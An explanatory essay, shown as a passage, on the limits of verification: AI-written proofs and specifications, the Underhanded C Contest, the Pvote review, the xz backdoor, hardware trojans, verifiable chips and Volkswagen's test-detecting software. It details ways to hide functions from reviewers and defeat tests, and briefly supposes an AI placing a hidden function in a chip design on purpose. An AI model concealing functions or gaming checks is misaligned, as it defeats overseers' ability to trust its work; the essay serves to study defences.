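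Keles (2026), who supports formal verification, complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". In this project, the phrase has a narrow meaning. Each proof concerns a single-threaded program, one that does a single thing at a time, running with a fixed amount of memory on a model of Linux. The proofs don't cover library functions that the entry point never calls. The model excludes problems with multiple threads, code that the program loads from other files as it runs, and misbehaving hardware. The programs are compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, whereas most servers and phones use other designs. Using a different compiler or processor design produces a different binary, and the theorem doesn't automatically apply to it.

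The no-crash property itself leaves out even more. The document importer from the first section finishes normally and reports success when it writes a stray file, so it could fully satisfy a no-crash theorem. So could syft, which prints the password and exits, and LocalAI, which discloses the server's password file. Of the flaws in the previous section, these proofs mainly address the memory errors.

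Programmers can extend the property by adding assertions, which are lines of code that stop the program if some condition is false. The theorem covers failed assertions too. If a programmer asserts that every file name stays inside the import folder, the no-crash theorem also rules out files outside that folder, but the programmer still has to think of the rule.

Part of the project went beyond crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the format. Two programmers had already written that document, but most software has no written description of what it should do.

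### When an AI writes the specification

Somebody must therefore write the missing specifications, and AI models increasingly do that too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software kit's code into formal languages and look for errors. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, accept that the bugs are real but object that a run like this doesn't yet show that the code is correct, because the proofs apply to the AI's translation and the difficult work is now choosing the right model and property.

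A translation can be wrong because it fixes a bug in the original. Consider a spinlock, which lets one thread of a program use some data while the others wait. To take the lock, a thread checks that it is free and marks it as taken. Correct code does both in a single indivisible step. If a programmer made them separate steps, two threads could both find the lock free and take it. An AI model translating this faulty code could, from habit, describe the usual single step. It could then give a valid proof that two threads never hold the lock at the same time, even though the program still has the bug.

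*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely AI-written models of systems match the real code. The benchmark asks an AI model to describe a system in TLA<sup>+</sup>, a language that represents a system as a set of states and the steps between them. It covers eleven systems, from a spinlock (213 lines of code) to part of the coordination service ZooKeeper (5,360 lines). Automatic checks test whether the description has valid grammar, runs, matches the code and satisfies rules such as "at most one thread holds the lock".

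To check the match, the researchers add logging to the real program, run it and test whether the AI's description allows the recorded sequence of steps. The score is the share of logged actions that the description reproduces without error. A description that allowed any behavior would score well here but break the rules in the last check, so a good description has to pass both.

The AI models did well on small systems such as the spinlock but showed limited ability on large ones, such as implementations of Raft, a method for getting several computers to agree on a shared record. Cheng and colleagues note that few descriptions matched the code in fine detail. The AI models of 2025 were much weaker than current ones, so those results are probably out of date, but the distinction between a description that runs and one that matches the program still applies.

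Andrews and Zhang tackle the problem with current models and much more testing. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython into Lean line by line, and ran each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and 16% of CPython was complete. The effort produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

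Anthropic's project included a similar comparison. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that it follows CPython's rules. The researchers also ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both this interpreter and CPython, and OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining disagreements, about 850, were all known edge cases. In both projects, the proof covers every input to the modeled program, but the evidence that the model matches the real program comes from a sample, so the limits of testing still apply, but only to that match.

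Matching the code perfectly isn't enough either, because a faithful copy of the LocalAI function would also let strangers read the password file. That counts as a fault only if a specification states what the function is for, and comparing that statement with the code can't confirm that it is right.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* gives examples of how such statements go wrong. The company, which works on cryptographic proofs, let the AI model write definitions that everyone else would have to take on trust. Claude repeatedly swapped the order of "for every" and "there is". The order matters because "for every lock there is a key that opens it" doesn't mean the same as "there is a key that opens every lock", but a swap is easy to miss in a page of symbols. Claude also defined cheaters who were too weak, because they lacked information that a real cheater would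 have had by that stage. A proof of security against these weak cheaters can be valid without showing that the system is secure against real ones.

These appear to have been honest mistakes. The company never caught Claude slipping in an unproved assumption, and where a faulty definition weakened a theorem, Claude sometimes proved the stronger version anyway. The company still recommends that people write the trusted definitions by hand and leave only the proofs to the AI. This limits the damage, but people also write wrong definitions, so care is still needed.

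Relying on a machine-checked proof means trusting more than its definitions. In a review of proofs about SP1, a system made by Succinct, the Ethereum Foundation lists other things that must be trusted: the formal description of the RISC-V processor, the tools that translate that description and the program into Lean, the wording of the theorems, and any assumptions the theorems rely on. An error in any of these could result in a valid proof of the wrong claim.

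Google DeepMind's verification of Signal, an encrypted messaging service, gives an idea of how much reading remains. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), people guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents searched for proofs on their own. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code of Signal's main library and cover far more than crashes. One proven property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Another is that a conversation can become secret again after such a theft.

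The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor. A reviewer can leave the proof to the checker and concentrate on the trusted lines, which are 250 times fewer. But 26,000 lines is still about three times the length of seL4's C code, and the reviewer has to notice errors as small as a swapped "for every". The theorems also cover only the library. An app built on it could write decrypted messages to unprotected storage, as Thompson and Whittaker's media player did with films, and all the theorems would still hold.

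## Programs written to hide a function from a reader

Reviewers of a definition or program mostly look for honest mistakes. An author who wants to deceive them can write a program that reads well and does its stated job, but also contains a concealed function that reviewers can miss even with every line available to them.

### The Underhanded C Contest

In 2004, Daniel Horn ran a contest for programs that seem to count votes correctly but produce a false total, ideally only on election day, so that tests on other days pass. It inspired Scott Craver, who teaches information security at Binghamton University, to start the Underhanded C Contest in 2005. In the contest's *FAQ*, he recalls his surprise that even a short program for counting characters could fail on one chosen day. C is a widely used programming language that gives programmers direct control of memory, and therefore many ways to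 make mistakes. Entrants write a simple C program that also performs a covert task. Past tasks listed on the contest's *About* page include shaving money from financial transactions and leaking information to an eavesdropper.

The rules favor short, readable programs. An entry also earns more points if the attacker can easily trigger the hidden behavior, if that behavior rarely happens by accident, and if a reader who finds the flaw could mistake it for an innocent error. A visual trick, such as a letter l that looks like the digit 1, counts as much as exploiting an obscure language feature.

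For the 2015 round, Craver worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that tries to reduce the danger from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In the task, two countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads, and inspectors must confirm that each warhead is real. A gamma-ray scan would show this, because plutonium produces a pattern of peaks that other materials can't easily imitate, but it would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The countries therefore agree on a program that compares the scan with a trusted reference scan and reports only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write the comparison so that it reliably rejects fakes, except under unusual conditions that the host country can arrange.

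The specification already forbids the hidden behavior here, since it requires the program to answer "no" to a fake. An attempt to prove that the program applies its stated formula to every scan should therefore fail. Tests will probably pass, though, because the tester doesn't know which conditions to try.

*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, posting as XcottCraver, 2016) reports more than 40 entries. Entrants put their explanations in a separate file, so the judges could first read each program without knowing how its trick worked. About a third of the entries used the same basic trick, a calculation with no defined result, such as zero divided by zero. Few of these made the shortlist, partly because C programmers notice a division that lacks a check for zero. Other entries required the host country to tamper with the computer, for example by changing its clock. Inspection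 experts told the judges that they couldn't rule this out, given who might have custody of the machine, but the judges still tended to prefer flaws that the scanned object could trigger by itself.

The winning program, by Linus Åkesson, is only about 60 lines long. It compares the scans by a standard method, but two of its files use different formats for storing numbers. Each file makes sense on its own, but the mismatch causes the program to misread both scans, so a fake with most of its nuclear material removed can pass as genuine. Craver commented that a reader who misses the mismatch will find nothing suspicious in the rest of the code.

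The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* warned that a program like this could let a state take credit for disarmament without disarming. At the time, there were no standards for writing or reviewing such software.

### Why the contest gives no detection rate

The contest shows that a short, clear program can hide a serious flaw, but not how often reviewers would miss one. The judges chose the most successful deceptions from a large field, and the published results don't include how many flaws the judges spotted before reading the explanations.

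The judges also knew that every entry contained a planted flaw, so they had more reason to keep looking than someone reading a routine change. Unlike ordinary reviewers, they never had to decide whether an odd piece of code was hostile, because the contest included no honest programs.

That second difference matters a lot when sabotage is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one change in 10,000 is malicious, and that a reviewer catches 90% of malicious changes but wrongly suspects 5% of honest ones. The reviewer would have a 90% chance of flagging the one attack, but would also raise about 500 false alarms. Someone would have to investigate every flagged change, and the attacker could escape detection with an explanation as good as the honest authors' explanations.

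### The Pvote review

Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner came closer to a measurement in 2007, when they inserted a deliberate bug into Pvote for part of an expert review. They had designed Pvote, a program for voting machines, to be as secure and as easy to verify as possible. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces Wagner's account of the setup.

The reviewers knew that a marked region of 100 lines contained at least one bug. They also had a document that argued in detail why the original program was secure. Yee and Wagner told the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. However, they promised to answer truthfully any question whose answer the reviewers could have checked themselves, such as how the program behaves when it runs, which saved time without giving away the bug.

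Yee and Wagner chose a bug that the usual election test would not reveal. Officials running this test cast some ballots, typically with at least one vote for each candidate, and check the totals. Reviewers could therefore find the bug only by reading the code.

Most reviewers get much less help than the Pvote reviewers did. They don't know whether a program contains a planted bug or which 100 lines to read, and an attacker has no reason to answer their questions honestly. The Pvote bug was also added later to a program built for easy review, whereas a contestant can design the whole program around the flaw. Any success rate from the Pvote review would therefore overestimate how often reviewers find bugs planted in ordinary code. Wagner released the altered program in 2013 as a public puzzle, and his post leaves out both the bug and the original reviewers' results. The post therefore can't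 supply the detection rate that the contest lacks, but the review's setup is a good basis for measuring one, particularly if some reviewers receive an unaltered program.

### The xz backdoor

In 2024, a concealed function came close to wide release in xz Utils, a free set of file compression tools that many Linux systems depend on. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, spent more than two years gaining trust within the project, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Jia Tan's first contribution, in October 2021, was harmless. Other accounts, probably fakes, then complained that Lasse Collin, who maintained xz as an unpaid hobby, was too slow and should hand over control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and from March 2023 also published releases.

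The xz release of February 24, 2024 contained a *backdoor*, a concealed way into a computer. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads part of xz. On those systems, the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands without logging in. Random testing would not have found it, since a tester would have had to guess the key.

Reading the public code would not have revealed the whole backdoor either. Jia Tan hid most of it in files that looked like test data. Such files are common in compression software, which has to handle damaged and unusual input, and people can't read them like a program. The script that activated the hidden code was only in the packaged release. In *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin, writing as Larhzu, confirms that the script was never in the public repository and that the files are harmless without it.

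Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks after the release. Commenting as andresfreund (2024) on *A backdoor in xz*, he explained that he was measuring the speed of other software and wanted the computer to be as idle as possible. Login processes were using a surprising amount of processor time, even though they were rejecting wrong user names immediately. He hadn't noticed any delay when logging in, although many accounts credit slow logins for the discovery. He traced the activity to the xz library and remembered an odd error from an automated test a few weeks earlier. He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences".

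Freund (2024) later measured the delay and reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. The backdoor used the extra time to search the program's memory for the places it needed to change. A test of who could log in would have passed, but Freund was observing something else and knew roughly what was normal.

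The backdoor was also designed to avoid this kind of attention. It stayed inactive under some debugging tools, and at first Freund couldn't reproduce the delay when he started the login program by hand.

Other people had seen a warning sign earlier. On March 4, Red Hat's systems began to report memory errors in the code that started the backdoor. Jia Tan responded with a fix that was only a distraction, then removed the errors by replacing the test files that contained the hidden code, and publicly explained that the new files would be easier to reproduce. The warning therefore led to an improved backdoor. An unexpected effect can expose a hidden function, but the person who caused the effect may be among those best able to explain it.

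*XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) notes that the discovery came weeks before Debian and Red Hat Linux would have adopted the affected version. Some preliminary versions of Linux systems already included it. In late February, a programmer had proposed a change that would have stopped the login program from loading xz on these systems, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* mentions speculation that this rushed the attack. A less rushed attacker might have left a smaller delay or none. The case can't show how common such backdoors are, because those that nobody noticed aren't on record.

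### Rejecting code that is unclear

A reviewer doesn't have to understand everything an author submits, and can reject whatever is unclear and ask for something simpler. The author then has to make the program readable. In *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Wheeler (2020) assumes that reviewers can reject openly obscure code, since its obscurity is reason enough not to trust it. He was more interested in code that looks clear.

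Wheeler examined 40 entries from Horn's vote-counting contest, including two of his own, and chose five simple countermeasures:

- Run the program with a tool that detects reads and writes outside the permitted memory.
- Restrict macros, which replace one piece of program text with another before the compiler translates it.
- Ban names containing a lowercase l or capital O that readers could confuse with 1 or 0.
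- Color and reformat the text so that active code can't pass for a comment.
- Turn on a large set of compiler warnings.

At least one of these measures caught 30 of the 40 entries. A thirty-first escaped only because the compiler's check for misleading indentation was apparently faulty. Wheeler judged that six of the remaining nine would make a reviewer suspicious anyway, for instance because they were strangely repetitive. Only three would escape the measures without making a reviewer suspicious. One of these checks for a lowercase "n" twice instead of checking for "n" and then "N", which looks just like a typing error.

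This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of future attacks the measures would catch. Wheeler chose them after studying the entries, and he acknowledges that some people might call this unfair. He wanted to show that a few general rules can catch many deceptions. He predicted most of the memory tool's results from how it works. All 40 programs were malicious, so the figures don't include false alarms that the rules would raise in honest code. The entrants also didn't know what the detection rules would be, and Wheeler recommends keeping the details of some countermeasures private so that attackers can't prepare for all of them.

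Wheeler also found that a hint doesn't always make a planted flaw easy to find. For four entries, the contest's explanation was wrong or misleading, or the published code lacked the attack. According to one explanation, a swap between the letter O and a zero caused the false count. The code did contain that swap, but the false count came mainly from a different error. Another entry's published program contained no attack, and he left it out of the 40.

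His measures would probably have missed Åkesson's warhead program. It stays within its memory and uses no misleading macros or comments. Its error is a mismatch between the number formats in two files, which a C compiler normally checks one at a time. Asking Åkesson for a simpler program would hardly have helped, since his was already short and used a standard method. Requiring both files to share one definition of the number format would have prevented the error, but someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand.

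Pvote's authors had made it as easy to verify as they could, but they still found a place for a bug that they thought would challenge expert reviewers. A reviewer who rejects only unclear code has no reason to reject a clear line that is wrong.

Demanding clarity works much better against the xz backdoor. A strict reviewer could have refused any test file that nobody could regenerate from readable instructions, and any release containing a script that was missing from the public repository. Either rule would have blocked the attack in the form it took. After Freund's discovery, Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository. However, the rules would also block honest projects that use unreadable test files or add scripts when they package a release. They also need an independent person to enforce them, and at xz the attacker published the releases.

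Some programs can't be made clear to a general reader. Wheeler notes that many winners of a similar contest for cryptography exploited technical weaknesses in the cryptographic methods themselves, and he concludes that specialists have to review such code. For ordinary software, his results suggest that strict rules are worthwhile, because they remove many ways to hide a function and force an attacker to write plain code that only appears to do the right thing.

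AI models could greatly reduce the work this kind of review takes. In Anthropic's study, a model that had the relevant rule found nearly every logic bug by reading the code, and the warhead task has a clearly stated rule. But the bugs in the study were accidental, and an attacker with access to the same model can have it review draft after draft and submit the first in which it finds nothing wrong.

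## Chips altered to carry a hidden circuit

Reviewers can't read a finished chip the way they can read a program. Most companies that design chips send a layout file to a *foundry*, a specialized factory that makes the chips for them. Someone at the foundry, or someone who intercepts the file, could change the circuit before production.

A malicious change to a chip is called a *hardware trojan*. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) explains that most trojans have two parts. The *trigger* is a small circuit that detects a rare condition, such as a particular value in the chip's memory. The *payload* is the circuit that then does the harm, for example by leaking an encryption key, corrupting data or draining the battery.

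Nobody knows how common trojans are. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) noted that all the examples at the time came from academic research. The experiments in this section also use trojans or stand-ins that researchers made.

### Why ordinary chip tests miss a trojan

Factories test chips for manufacturing defects, such as a broken wire, by feeding in a set of input patterns and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. A defect usually spoils the output for many inputs, so a modest set of patterns will probably reveal it. A trojan with a 64-bit trigger leaves every output correct unless the test patterns happen to include the trigger, which is as unlikely here as in software. A trigger can also depend on an internal timer that runs longer than the test.

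Some trojans can pass tests without relying on a trigger. Becker and colleagues designed one for the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which programs can use to make encryption keys. The generator computes each output from 256 random bits, and the trojan fixes all but 32 of them at values the attacker knows. The output still passes a standard set of statistical tests for randomness, but it has only 2<sup>32</sup> possible values (about 4.3 billion), few enough for an attacker to try them all.

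The generator also had a built-in self-test, which ran it on the same input each time and compared a short checksum of the output with a stored value. Becker and colleagues chose the fixed bits so that the altered output still produced the stored checksum. The test was good at finding accidental defects, because they are unlikely to leave the checksum unchanged.

### Comparing a chip with its design

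Inspectors can also look for a trojan without activating it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on four chips that Moos had designed during his doctorate. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, called 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers (nm); smaller numbers mean smaller parts. Designers build such chips from *standard cells*, ready-made groups of transistors that each do one simple logical operation. Filler cells, which do no logic, occupy the gaps.

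Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that a red team couldn't alter finished chips, so it altered their design files instead, creating ten differences between each chip and its file. Each chip had four logic cells where the altered file showed filler, and six cells of a different type from those in the file. The blue team didn't know where the changes were or exactly what to look for.

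The blue team milled and etched away the back of each chip to reach the layer that contains the cells. It photographed this layer with an electron microscope and lined up the pictures with the design file. Where the file showed filler, software checked for *vias*, metal connections that appear as bright dots in logic cells. The software compared each remaining cell with another on the same chip with the same label in the file.

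| Generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among about 3.4 million cells. It found every added cell, and the three changes it missed were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip.

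False alarms were rare enough to be manageable. The software wrongly flagged 517 cells, about one in 6,600, so a person would have to check about 15 flagged cells for each real change. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms, which are harder to resolve because a single speck can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip.

The photographed areas were only one to two square millimeters. Photographing a chip of 100 square millimeters at the speed achieved on the 28 nm chip would take about five months. Microscopes built for imaging chips could presumably do it faster.

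### Cells that look alike

The red team placed its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would look for replacements that are hard to see. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the same pictures to test how well an attacker could find them. They combined up to 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the via patterns of all pairs with the same width but different functions.

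Most pairs of cells were easy to tell apart, but five pairs at 28 nm, one at 40 nm and one at 90 nm had identical via patterns, so sharper pictures of the same kind wouldn't separate them. The two cells in each of these pairs do opposite jobs. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0, while the matching buffer passes the 1 on unchanged.

A few swaps like this can disable a security check. In a layout for Ibex, a small processor with a public design, Dorschel and colleagues replaced two 28 nm cells with their opposites. The circuit that decides whether a program may perform a restricted operation then always allowed it. They simulated the processor but didn't manufacture it. This trojan has no trigger, so a tester could expose it by running a program that attempts a forbidden operation. Adding a trigger would require many more swaps.

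The three misses in the original experiment had a different cause. Dorschel and colleagues' new method, which compares the positions of vias, found all 24 replaced cells, including those three, and reduced the false alarms for replaced cells at 28 nm from 343 to 91. But at 65 nm it misclassified bright spots in the pictures as vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms, compared with six for the old method. The researchers therefore suggest using both methods.

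They also found that they could defend against the identical pairs by barring the nine cell types involved from the 28 nm design. This increased the chip's area by 0.013% and worsened its speed and power use by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but only in place of a cell that looks different. Wheeler's rules for source code similarly exclude whatever is easy to confuse. The chip rule has a firmer basis, because a library contains only a few hundred types of cell and researchers can compare every relevant pair.

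### Changes to the material itself

An attacker who can alter the manufacturing process can make cells that aren't in the library. A transistor's behavior depends on *dopants*, small amounts of other elements added to the silicon. Becker and colleagues showed that changing the dopants in a few transistors can hold a cell's output constant without altering its shape or wiring. They built their random number trojan this way. Their paper, quoted in Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, described such trojans as resistant to "fine-grain optical inspection".

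A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can reveal the dopants after all. They used an effect engineers already relied on to analyze faulty chips. Their test chip contained an anti-copying circuit that hides its function by the same principle as the trojan.

The inspection takes more work because it has to cover a layer that needs up to 16 times as many images as a wiring layer. Dorschel and colleagues expect good dopant images of a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to get, and they left them out of their study. An inspector who also left them out would miss a dopant trojan, even though a method for finding it has existed since 2014.

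### Inspecting a sample of chips

These inspections destroy the chip, so a buyer can inspect only some of a batch and must use chips that haven't been inspected. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that if the attack were valuable enough, a foundry could pay for a second set of *masks*, the stencils that define a chip's pattern, and put the trojan in only part of the batch.

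Suppose 1% of the chips contain a trojan and the buyer inspects 20 chosen at random. The chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. By the rule of three, the buyer would need about 300 clean chips to be 95% confident that the share with a trojan is below 1%. Photographing 300 chips at 36 hours each would take one microscope 450 days. Even then, the few altered chips could be in the machines that matter most to the attacker.

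Buyers can test every chip without destroying any by measuring signals such as power use and comparing them with those of a *golden chip*, one known to be free of trojans. But a buyer who suspects the only foundry that can make the chip may have no golden chip. The buyer can instead measure a few chips, destroy them to confirm that they are clean, and keep the measurements as the reference. A small trojan may still go undetected, because ordinary chips differ slightly from one another and the measurements are noisy.

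Designers can also build trojan detectors into the chip, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that the foundry makes the detectors too and can alter them.

### Leaving no room for a trojan

Knechtel and colleagues tested whether designers could prevent trojans by leaving no space for them. Four teams totaling 23 designers spent about 3,240 hours hardening the layouts of six encryption circuits. Three attackers spent about 1,080 hours trying to insert 36 different trojans. The exercise used a 7 nm process that Arizona State University and ARM had developed for academic use, and nobody manufactured the chips.

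Ordinary layouts leave a lot of space. In the six originals, cells filled 53% to 84% of the available sites. The defenders shrank the chips, moved cells together and filled gaps with extra working parts. The attackers countered by removing unneeded parts and shrinking oversized cells. On one circuit, the winning team removed every gap of 20 or more adjacent sites, but the attackers still inserted a trojan for leaking data without breaking a manufacturing rule.

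The defenses made attacks harder. During the contest, the attackers' automatic methods could place every trojan in every layout, but doing so usually broke manufacturing rules or upset the circuit's timing. Against the three best teams, only one of 108 attempts had no such fault. After the contest, the attackers improved their methods and raised that number to 18. They estimated that 84% of the attempts would succeed fully if they also repaired faults by hand.

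That 84% probably overstates the attackers' advantage, because the defenders had no chance to respond to the improved methods and the organizers told the attackers which parts of each circuit held secrets. But the defenders had to protect the whole layout, while each trojan added less than 0.5% to the number of cells, and no team prevented all the trojans.

Inspection could catch some of what hardening misses. These trojans consist of added cells, and Puschner and colleagues found every added cell on their four chips. Whether their method would work as well at 7 nm is unknown.

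### When the design is under suspicion

Comparing a chip with its design file reveals a trojan only if the file doesn't contain it too. Puschner and colleagues explicitly assume that the original layout is free of backdoors. Dorschel and colleagues make the same assumption, which they say rules out dishonest employees, compromised design software and malicious circuit blocks from other companies. If any of these puts a trojan into the design, the foundry will reproduce it, and even a perfect inspection will find no difference between the chip and the file.

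When an AI designs a chip, its design file becomes the reference. Comparing the manufactured chip with that file would still protect the buyer against changes made by the foundry, but it would not reveal a hidden function that the AI had included, whether by accident or on purpose.

The risk depends on how much of the design the AI produced. If people wrote the logic and the AI only arranged the cells, their logic can serve as the reference design. Knechtel and colleagues required each hardened layout to be functionally equivalent to the original circuit. A complete proof of equivalence would expose any trojan that changes an output, however rare its trigger, but it could miss a circuit that only wastes power or emits a signal.

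If the AI also chose the logic, people have no independent version to compare it with and must examine the design itself. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* states that careful analysis of the design data can reveal trojans added at this stage. That seems optimistic when a 60-line C program can hide a flaw. Finding trojans would be harder still in circuits that engineers can't explain, such as the AI-designed radio chips covered later.

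### Checking each output instead

Users can also check the chip's answers instead of examining the chip. The simplest method is to repeat each calculation on a trusted processor, but this limits them to the trusted processor's speed. They can also have two foundries make the chip and compare the two versions' answers, but this fails if the foundries cooperate. Few foundries can make the most advanced chips, so buyers of those chips have little choice of foundry.

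Wahby, Howald and colleagues proposed a cheaper check in *Verifiable ASICs* (2016). (An ASIC is a chip built for one particular task.) An advanced but untrusted chip does the calculation and produces a proof that each answer is correct. A slower chip from a trusted foundry checks the proof and rejects the answer if the proof fails.

The method treats the calculation as layers of additions and multiplications, and the checker works backward from the output:

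1. The untrusted chip's claim about one layer implies a claim about the layer before it. The chip supports this with a series of short polynomials, expressions such as 3*r*<sup>2</sup> + 5*r* + 1.
2. For each polynomial, the checker picks a random number *r*, and the chip has to justify the polynomial's value at that number. Two different polynomials of this kind agree for at most two values of *r*. If the chip's claim was false, the new claim is therefore almost certainly false too.
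3. After the last layer, the remaining claim is about the inputs. The checker has the inputs, so it can test this claim itself.

A wrong answer gets through only if one of the random numbers happens to be a value where a false polynomial agrees with the true one. For a calculation with *d* layers of *G* operations and an output of *Y* numbers, using arithmetic on *p* possible values, the probability is below:

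(log<sub>2</sub> *Y* + 5*d* log<sub>2</sub> *G*) / *p*

With 20 layers of 16,384 operations, 16,384 output numbers and *p* = 2<sup>61</sup> − 1, this comes to 1,414 / (2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>), or about 6 in 10<sup>16</sup>.

This result doesn't depend on who designed or made the untrusted chip. Wahby and colleagues explicitly allow for a maliciously designed one, so the method would also work for an AI-designed chip. Nobody has to find a rare trigger in advance, because the checker examines every answer in use, including the one that the trigger spoils. The checker can't supply the right answer, however, so an attacker could still stop the system from working. Users also need to trust the checker and know exactly which calculation they want.

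In earlier systems, producing a proof took at least 100,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. Wahby and colleagues' system, Zebra, was much better suited to hardware, but it beat a trusted chip doing the calculation alone only when the trusted foundry's technology was more than a decade behind and the task consisted naturally of tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. In two suitable tasks, Zebra did about two to three times better than the trusted chip. It still used orders of magnitude more resources than the advanced chip would have used without any check.

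These estimates came from simulations and a cost model, not from finished chips. They are also ten years old, so newer proof systems may well do better.

A chip can leak secrets even when its answers are proved correct. In a second example, Becker and colleagues altered the power use of two small parts of an encryption circuit. The circuit still computed every output correctly, so a checker like Zebra's would accept them all, but anyone who knew about the change could work out the secret key by measuring the circuit's power use.

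Wahby and colleagues deal with leaks by assuming that the untrusted chip is isolated from everything except the checker, which they suggest might require separate power supplies and shielding. They treat removing hidden channels as a separate problem. Even an isolated chip could leak information through the checker's rejections. If operators expect occasional hardware faults, a malicious chip could give wrong answers in a pattern that slowly sends a message to anyone who can see when it fails.

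## Diesel cars and buses with functions the official test missed

Most of the concealed functions described so far stay inactive until a rare trigger occurs, but Volkswagen's diesel software made the cars pollute more in normal driving. It detected the official emissions test and ran the exhaust controls fully only during that test.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls such software a *defeat device*. The Clean Air Act already prohibited defeat devices, but the test didn't reveal the software because a car passes whether it cleans its exhaust all the time or only during the test.

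### A test that software can recognize

The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog and harm the lungs. To measure them, a laboratory puts the car on rollers, and a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The main American schedule covers 17.8 kilometers in 1,877 seconds and never exceeds about 91 km/h. Fixed conditions let a regulator compare one car with another, but they also let software recognize the test. According to Space War's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests*, the code checked the distance, the speed and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. Passing such a test even 1,000 times is evidence only about the car's emissions on that one schedule.

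### Three cars on California roads

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that diesel cars in Europe emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on certain road routes. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, then hired West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on American roads. CAFEE (2019), a set of slides from the university's emissions center, puts the award for this work at about $69,000, roughly a third of the proposed budget.

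*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported on three cars, Vehicles A, B and C. The researchers rented two and got the third from a private owner. A and B had the same engine but removed nitrogen oxides differently. A stored the gases in a trap and converted them later, while B and C injected urea into the exhaust. The researchers loaded portable analyzers into each car and drove five routes: a highway, three city centers and a mountain road. A and B also took the official test at the California regulator's laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometer.

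| Car | Official test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Vehicle B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Vehicle C | – | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

Several innocent explanations were unlikely. The road tests started with a warm engine, so the results didn't reflect how badly exhaust systems work when cold. None of the cars indicated a fault, and the researchers had compared the portable equipment with laboratory instruments. One city route largely retraced the Los Angeles drive that engineers had used to develop the official schedule, and A and B were far over the limit there too. A diesel car could meet the limit on most roads, as vehicle C did.

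The researchers found one partial cause. Vehicle A emitted 19% to 97% more nitrogen oxides on trips during which its soot filter burned itself clean, but that increase is far less than a factor of 15. The researchers did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars. The university's WVU Today (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

### From a discrepancy to an admission

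California's regulator followed up on the results. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used defeat devices, after the EPA and California demanded an explanation. The cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests.

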